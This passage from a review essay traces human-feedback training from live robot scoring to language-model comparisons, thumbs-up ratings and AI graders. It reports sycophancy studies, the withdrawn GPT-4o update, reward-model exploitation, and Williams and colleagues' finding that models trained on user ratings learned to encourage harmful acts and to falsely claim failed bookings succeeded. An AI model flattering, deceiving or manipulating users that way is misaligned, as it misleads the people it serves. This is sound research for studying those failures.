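Stronger evidence is that agents did worse when the program compared scores from the whole session instead of five-second windows. Shifts in trainers' scales would explain this, but a short window also keeps the agent in roughly the same situation. If a trainer gives low scores whenever the agent is lost, whatever it does next, comparing distant moments would be misleading even if the trainer's scale never changed. Comparing scores from the same situation avoids this problem because V(s) cancels, which follows from MacGlashan and colleagues'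 account of feedback.

Short windows don't always help, either. Yu and colleagues compared STEADY with a method that treated a score as positive if it was above the average of the last 20. That method did 6.1 points worse than STEADY, the largest gap of any they tried. When a robot makes a series of good moves, such a rule has to count some of them as bad. Pref-GUIDE uses the scores in a window only to rank behaviour, so it doesn't have to class any move as bad.

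Yu and colleagues have the clearest evidence that scores change over time, because their workers judged the same clips twice. Checking whether the workers still ranked the clips in the same order could also show whether they had changed their scale or their standard, but the paper reports only how often the judgements matched and how the averages and overall patterns changed.

In ten minutes, a trainer gives about 1,200 live scores with a mouse, while a rater who needs 3 to 5 seconds per answer could make 120 to 200 pairwise comparisons. Nobody in these studies trained agents on both kinds of feedback and compared the results.

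### From scores to corrections

Researchers still study live feedback, but in much of the newer work the trainer gives something other than a score. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the trainer says how the last action should change, for example "more to the left". A network learns to predict these corrections, and its predictions are used to adjust the agent's actions while it explores. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training needed by about a third, and good-or-bad scores took five times as many labels to achieve the same. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, scores took almost ten times as many labels as corrections.

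Programs supplied the feedback in both comparisons, and they always had access to the right direction. Schiavi and colleagues used human feedback only in a final navigation test, with the trained policy running on a real robot. Even so, corrections meet a need already seen in Sophie's Kitchen, where players tried to use rewards to tell the robot what to do next.

People can also take control themselves. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience in remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot and took over when they disliked what it was doing. They tended to step in when it had stopped making progress. The person's action had a higher estimated long-term value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as hints that the robot need not copy exactly.

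*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that accepts corrections in ordinary language. It updates its reward function after each correction, so the next movement the person sees reflects her comments. In tests with real users' corrections, the system had learned what they wanted by the end of the sequence.

Some scoring has moved from live behaviour to recordings. In the human test by Kharyal and colleagues, people rated clips of up to 200 steps, because 50 steps were too short to judge the behaviour properly. A live trainer who scores every half-second cannot choose to watch for longer before each score.

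According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical contribution of research on live scoring is the discovery that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. Live scoring is still useful when a trainer can recognise a good move at once but can't say how to improve a bad one, and when the agent needs to learn within minutes. It works best alongside another source of reward. GUIDE's maze games, for example, already reward the agent for finding the treasure, and the trainer only has to help it get there the first few times.

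## Which problems persist when language models learn from comparisons

Language models learn from comparisons in much the same way as the simulated robots did, except that the rater chooses between two written answers to a prompt instead of two clips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models this way to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the varied requests OpenAI's customers send. Unlike the robots, a language model in these studies gets one reward per prompt, after writing its whole answer, and each prompt is unrelated to the last. The comparisons also come from many people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whereas a TAMER agent had a single trainer.

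### Delay and guidance

A rater's reaction time doesn't matter when both answers stay on the screen until she decides. Giving one reward per answer also prevents the positive reward cycles that live scores could produce, because the language model can't earn the same reward repeatedly within an answer. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answer is best, so researchers can put the zero point wherever they like. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged a reward of zero.

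It is still hard to tell which action earned the reward. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is one action. The Reddit summaries could be almost 48 tokens long, nearly twice the number of steps in an Atari clip. If a summary is good apart from one invented fact, the rater's choice doesn't show the program where the mistake is. The program therefore trains another network to predict the final reward from the text written so far, and a token gets credit if the prediction rises after it. This network learns from rewards for whole summaries, so the program again has to combine many judgements to find the words that mattered.

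Raters have little reason to reward an answer for what they want the model to do next, because training treats each answer as the end of the task. In a conversation, however, a rater can pick a reply because of where it would lead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

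Steering a conversation conflicted with judging its replies when raters had to provoke harmful replies so that the model could learn to avoid them. In early versions of the task, raters had to steer the conversation towards harm while picking the less harmful reply, which confused some of them and led to mistakes. In the main dataset, they picked the more harmful reply instead. This removed the conflict, but the conversations then continued from the harmful replies, so the data never showed what a good reply would look like after the first turn. The model learned to refuse harmful requests but not to explain why they were harmful.

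People can also show a language model what to do by writing the answer themselves. Contractors for Ouyang and colleagues wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them before it learned from any comparisons. Players in the original version of Sophie's Kitchen couldn't demonstrate what to do, so many tried to use rewards to show it.

### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, explained their own choices on practice examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the raters who performed worst. Even so, two raters who judged the same pair of summaries chose the same one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Carelessness can't fully explain the disagreement, because the researchers agreed with each other about as often.

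Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide what "helpful" meant. They selected raters for the quality of their writing and did not check the raters' choices, which matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time. Two later studies report similar rates of agreement. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of annotators compared answers from several language models. In *HREF* (2024), 16 people with university degrees, who had passed a test on easy pairs, judged answers in 11 categories, and agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% by category.

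| Work | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | About 63% |
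| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Two raters, with half a point if only one called a tie | 72% |
| *HREF* | Each rater and the other three | 67% |

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, so comparing agreement rates across studies doesn't show which study had better raters. Stiennon and colleagues found about 65% agreement when their least proficient raters compared two summaries from the same trained model, and about 85% when their best raters compared a weak summary with one written by a person. As models improve, their answers may become harder to tell apart. Screening raters doesn't guarantee agreement, since the raters with 77.3% agreement had not taken the screening test that the other group had passed.

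Pooling several judgements helps. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Simple arithmetic predicts almost the same gain. If each person independently misses the right answer 17% of the time, two people agree

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72%

of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies if 17% of people sincerely prefer the other summary, so it can't separate mistakes from differences of taste. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of their disagreement therefore came from things that one of them had missed or read differently, although discussion can also persuade people to adopt each other's tastes.

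Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs. They also asked raters how confident they were, but discarding the low-confidence choices made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't help either. A reward model can evidently learn from inconsistent raters if it has enough of their choices and their errors differ.

Errors that raters share don't average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which agreement checks would not detect. If a whole team is tired by the end of a long shift and starts picking whichever answer is easier to read, its members could agree more while their judgements get worse. The 2024 framework by Metz and colleagues also includes exhaustion and knowledge in the state in which a person gives feedback,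 but most comparison records contain neither.

### Checking for a change of standard

Stiennon and colleagues were concerned that raters' criteria might gradually shift, which they call labeler drift. To check for this, they included pairs in most batches that compared a summary from the same early model with one written by a Reddit user, and tracked how often raters preferred the model's summary. That rate stayed roughly constant, so they saw little sign of drift.

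Repeatedly comparing the same two sources of summaries is a better check for changes in raters' judgments than comparing average scores from different months, because the two sources stay the same while the newer models improve. It could still miss changes that cancel out. Raters might come to care more about accuracy, which favours one source, and more about style, which favours the other.

Bai and colleagues saw a possible sign of changing expectations when the gaps between some of their models looked smaller than in an earlier experiment. They think the main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but suggest that raters may also have become used to better models. If so, the effect would resemble the way live trainers stop praising a habit once the agent has learned it. Greater strictness alone would not shrink the gaps, because a rater comparing two answers would apply it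 to both. Raters would also have to change in another way, such as starting to see two weak answers as equally useless.

### From encouragement to agreement

Comparisons cancel out raters' general tendency to praise, like that of the players in Sophie's Kitchen, but not their liking for a feature that only one answer has. The best-studied example is sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them.

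In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) searched the helpfulness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues for a cause of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a formula to predict the rater's choice from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

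Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, although its exact rank depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. With everything else equal, any single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user who believed each one. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the mistake. To make the sycophantic answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

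The reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

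These numbers don't measure how often raters prefer sycophancy in ordinary data, because the researchers searched thousands of versions for the most convincing falsehood. They are more relevant to a capable model in training, since reinforcement learning also searches for responses that the reward model scores highly.

### How a small preference can grow

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users more if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. They also work out when a bias in raters' comparisons produces this difference in reward.

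The size of the effect depends on how far training can move the model. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's output for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for making an answer more likely than it was under the original model, π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this total on average multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

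Suppose a model agrees with the user in half its answers, and raters choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the best policy makes agreeing answers exp(0.24/0.05), or about 120 times, as likely as the others, so the model would agree with the user more than 99% of the time.

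The example leaves out other features that raters reward, such as truthfulness, and training may stop long before it reaches this policy. That may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in practice. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that a user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some forms of sycophancy became less common. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

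Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement in the reward, by just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. The method requires a way to recognise unwarranted agreement, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right.

### When agreement is deserved

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing comparisons counted any match with the user's beliefs, whether or not the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. It used three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the data published by Bai and colleagues; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's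 claim was valid. Its grades matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers 92% of the time in a check on 299 examples.

The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
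| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, which were common, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had a fact right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally like agreement. They also point out that if most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even though the raters chose well.

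Chatbot Arena is an exception, because its voters strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral and personal claims, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. The two groups saw different conversations, so their standards may not explain the difference. Still, it suggests that the amount of sycophancy in comparisons depends on who makes them and what the researchers ask for, both of which a developer can change.

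Preferring agreeable answers also differs from a trainer's wish to encourage. A player who praised Sophie was trying to help a pupil learn, whereas a rater who prefers an agreeable answer may enjoy being told that she is right. This explanation works only if the answer agrees with the rater's own view, so it could apply to Bai and colleagues' raters, who wrote their own messages. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged answers to an imaginary user's misconceptions. When these raters chose a sycophantic answer, they had probably failed to notice that it was wrong. Using independent raters can remove the effect of flattery, but raters who lack knowledge also need time, expertise or a way to check facts.

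### Long and confident answers

Length can influence both raters and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' best model tended to write longer summaries than Reddit users did, and raters preferred its summaries about 70% of the time. After the researchers corrected for length, the figure fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over one that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post, so the preference for length isn't purely a bias.

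A test with edited summaries gives clearer evidence. People made small changes to improve summaries, and a separate group compared the edited versions with the originals. This group chose the improved version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. The corresponding figures for the larger of the two reward models were 82.8% and 62.6%. People were thus somewhat biased against shorter summaries, and the reward model amplified that bias. Careful raters would not fully solve this problem, because part of the bias arises in training the reward model on their choices.

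The evidence on confidence is less direct. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, yet raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look well supported, and a rater has to click on it to find out whether it works. Sharma and colleagues' persuasive falsehoods are similar evidence. But neither study compared answers that made the same claim with different degrees of certainty, so neither shows how much confidence matters by itself.

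### When comparisons go out of date

As a language model changes, its answers become less like those in the stored comparisons, and the reward model can score them wrongly. The same problem occurred in Pong, where some agents played endless rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models on the same early reward model, letting some move further from the original model than others. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually those it scored highest tended to be the ones raters liked least. A penalty for moving away from the original model helps prevent this decline by keeping new answers close to those that raters have judged, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

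Bai and colleagues found a similar limit by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model on one reward model and used the other to check its answers. The two gave similar rewards until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher rewards than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to that reward model.

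To remedy this, they collected new comparisons of answers from the latest models roughly once a week for five weeks, and fit new reward models to the old and new data together. To test whether this helped, they trained two language models on equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 comparisons of answers from models already trained by reinforcement learning. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

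The datasets were the same size, so the improvement must have come from the kind of data. Fresher answers are the likely reason, but Bai and colleagues note that their raters probably also improved during the project, so the newer comparisons may have contained better judgements as well as better answers.

Collecting new comparisons also gets harder as the model improves. The final reward model, fitted to all the data, predicted 74% of choices between the original model's answers, 70% at the intermediate stage and 67% for the newest models. This suggests that good answers are harder to tell apart than poor ones. It doesn't show that old comparisons mislead, since the reward model had also learned from the new ones. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves raters with less to compare. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting answers from several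 versions of the model at once.

Another approach is to reweight old judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) describe a correction that multiplies each judgement of a logged answer by the new model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the old model's. If the new model is three times as likely to give the answer, the judgement counts three times as much. The correction can't help with answers that the old model never gave. This seriously limits its use in commercial systems, which usually show users only the most likely answer and so record few alternatives.

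Collecting comparisons continuously also gives researchers less time to check them. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, who collected judgements while the model was training. Its raters liked summaries that copied heavily from the original text, but the researchers thought these summaries were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches and checked the raters' choices between rounds.

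### The cost of careful reading

Short clips saved time because a rater could judge a pair of them in 3 to 5 seconds, but text takes much longer. For the Reddit summaries, a rater first read each summary alone and wrote down what she took it to mean, then read the post and compared the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours of raters' time, and they published 64,832 comparisons. If the total was 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, at least 20 times as long as a pair of Atari clips. The summaries were very short, so a long report or a computer program would take even longer to judge.

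Raters can save some reading by ranking several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons but requires reading only nine answers, perhaps with some rereading. Judging the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers.

Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are less informative than 36 independent choices. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C adds no information. A complete order of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could provide. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these comparisons together with the rest of the data, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

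Cutting the answers into short pieces, as Christiano and colleagues did with recordings, would save less time. A rater can often see from a second of video that a robot is falling, but she may need to read a whole argument to find its mistake. If she reads quickly instead, she misses errors, such as a broken link that she didn't click on.

### AI raters

Language models can do much of this reading themselves. The reward model for Claude 2 already combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness, as Sharma and colleagues describe. An AI rater doesn't get tired, and it can judge fresh answers as soon as a new model produces them. It can also judge each pair in both orders, which would reveal a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first but would require a human rater to read everything twice.

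Researchers often justify using an AI rater by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports such a test on 200 pairs of texts, in which raters chose the text in each pair that would better achieve a particular outcome. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.219 between GPT-4 and individual people and 0.170 between people. The paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute, but this test is easy to pass when people barely agree with one another.

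The instructions given to AI raters can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used 20 such sets of instructions to train copies of a small language model, with an AI judge scoring the answers. For each value, they also trained a copy with instructions that favoured the opposite.

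After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite values. Training widened the gap from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, and for supportiveness it reached 6 points. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so most of the sycophancy came from something other than the values.

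The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that an AI judge can pass on a bias that nobody intended, but not how often this happens in commercial training. Developers can at least read and rewrite the judge's instructions, whereas human raters may not know why they prefer one answer to another.

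## The return of scores on single answers

A comparison needs two answers to the same prompt, but a person using a chatbot normally sees only one. If she presses a thumbs-up button, the developer learns something about that answer without paying a rater or generating a second answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that such yes-or-no judgements are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use them: paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what users want.

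### Training on ratings and thumbs

The simplest way to use single scores is to fit a model that predicts them, as TAMER did. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and trained a reward model to predict the scores by minimizing the squared error. The predictions keep the meaning of the scale, so a developer can discard every answer with a predicted score below 3. Reward models fitted to comparisons have no fixed scale, and one that the team trained gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test.

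With thumbs, the program can do without a reward model. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, adjusts the language model directly, as DPO does, but needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. Its name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The program first measures how much more likely training has made an answer y to a prompt x:

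r(x, y) = ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the current model and π₀ the original one. With the default weights, the loss is

1 − σ(β[r(x, y) − z]) for a desirable answer

1 − σ(β[z − r(x, y)]) for an undesirable answer

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z is an estimate of the average r of the model's current answers.

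Suppose training has made each of the 100 tokens in an answer 10% more likely, so that r is 100 × ln 1.1, or about 9.5. If z is 2, the loss is 0.32 for an answer the user liked and 0.68 for one she disliked. If the model had changed so much that z was also 9.5, the loss would be 0.5 in both cases, the same as before training. The program therefore makes progress only by raising the probability of liked answers more than it raises the probability of the model's other answers.

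Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this reference point because they assume that people judge an answer against all the answers the model could give. MacGlashan and colleagues had described something similar in live trainers, whose praise depended on how the agent usually behaved. But the program calculates the reference point, z, from the model's probabilities, while a user has seen only a few answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably give too much weight to the answers they had judged most recently.

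KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on math word problems, a model trained with DPO got 40.0% right and one trained with KTO got 53.5%. KTO still reached 50.0% when the training data had only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs and half as much data. A simpler method, which gave good answers a reward of +1 and bad ones −1, did about as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

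These results show that a program can learn well without pairs. The researchers took their labels from datasets of comparisons, counting each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable, so the results don't show that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are reliable. Researchers have continued to extend the method, for example in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025).

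### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A developer can also add users' approval to other rewards. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

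OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI does not disclose the weight of this reward or how it was calculated from the thumbs data. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

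The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that each may have contributed in combination with the others. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. To separate the causes, the company would have had to train versions that each left out one change, and it reports no such test in its post-mortem.

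OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release, and its other evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. In such trials the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The ratings were a poor check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI evidently saw no serious problem in the side-by-side choices either. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

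In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can give advice a thumbs up or thumbs down seconds after reading it, long before knowing whether it was good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the study by Ouyang and colleagues, went further, writing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

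### Simulated users who reward the wrong answers

About six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a controlled study of what happens when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and a second language model generated each user's ratings of its answers. The researchers used KTO to train the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

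| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
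| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

In the first setting, the researchers varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It used details in users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart. Cobot had also learned what individual users liked, but the most harmful thing it could do was start too many roll calls. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

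The remedies worked only partly. Taking up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although the model did better on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

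Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how often real people give it. Asking for comparisons would not necessarily help, because a user who can't see that a booking has failed would probably choose a false confirmation over an honest error message. The researchers blame the feedback rather than KTO, and found similar results with another training method and with larger models.

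### Hearts from real users

Meta tested this kind of training on users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can hold a finger on an answer to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of answers. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether a user would add a heart. They raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% in the training data and counted the rest as negative examples.

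They then trained three versions of a larger language model, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
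| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are large in relative terms, but a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The 9.7% increase was barely statistically significant, and the test treated every prompt as independent even though one user could send many. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat.

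The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. A heart on a farewell may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the program credits the farewell. Late key presses caused a similar problem for live trainers.

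### Silence, praise and private scales

Meta's reward model for hearts treats a missing reaction as mild disapproval, whereas TAMER's program ignores silence. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. If users had simply forgotten to react at random, hearts would only have been harder to predict. Filtering the data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias against refusals.

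Hearts have no negative counterpart, so the training data recorded praise or no reaction, but no explicit criticism. The hearts also came from self-selected users, as Cobot's feedback did, and were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

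People also differ in how readily they press a heart. Researchers can standardise the scores of a rater who judges hundreds of answers, but they can't do this for a user who reacts only once. Meta's training method avoided part of this problem, because the program generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest predicted reward. Anything that made a heart equally likely for all four, such as an affectionate topic, did not affect which answer was chosen, but a general liking for cheerful answers did.

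The main advantage over live training is volume. If users give hearts to 0.1% of answers, the 100,000 hearts in the training data correspond to about 100 million answers, whereas a trainer in the Deep TAMER bowling experiment gave about 700 signals. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With so many people, one user's boredom or slip of the finger hardly matters. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted reward correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

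That correlation shows that the reward model can predict hearts, but not whether hearts are a useful measure. As evidence that they are, Han and colleagues report that people who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, with 8% higher odds for each additional 10 percentage points. But people who already liked the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it, and continued use doesn't show that its answers were right.

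### Ratings and preferences from the same raters

The case for scores is stronger when paid raters give them carefully. Wang and colleagues had each rater score two answers to the same prompt from 0 to 4, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. At least three people judged most pairs. The researchers discarded pairs on which the raters disagreed widely or showed no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

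They fitted reward models to each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers.

| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Choices alone | 91.5% |
| Choices, with stronger preferences counting more | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then choices with stronger preferences counting more | 93.7% |

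Multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to the strength of the preference, made comparisons perform almost as well as scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgements. Without preference strength, comparisons did slightly worse than scores on RewardBench, even though it tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, the same kind of choice that comparisons record.

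Scores and preferences also contain slightly different information, which may be why combining them worked best. The difference between two answers' scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But a five-point scale is too coarse to record some preferences. When two answers had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

The raters saw both answers when they gave these scores, so they had a reference that a chatbot user rating a single answer doesn't have. The result is good evidence for ratings collected this way, but weaker evidence for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports the narrower point about fitting. Reward models trained as ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on two datasets, with quality measured by another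 reward model.

### AI graders with one answer or two

When a language model grades answers, tone and length can sway it more if it compares two answers than if it scores each one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a grader preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the grader again. Averaged over four graders, the rewrites reversed about 35% of verdicts when the grader compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

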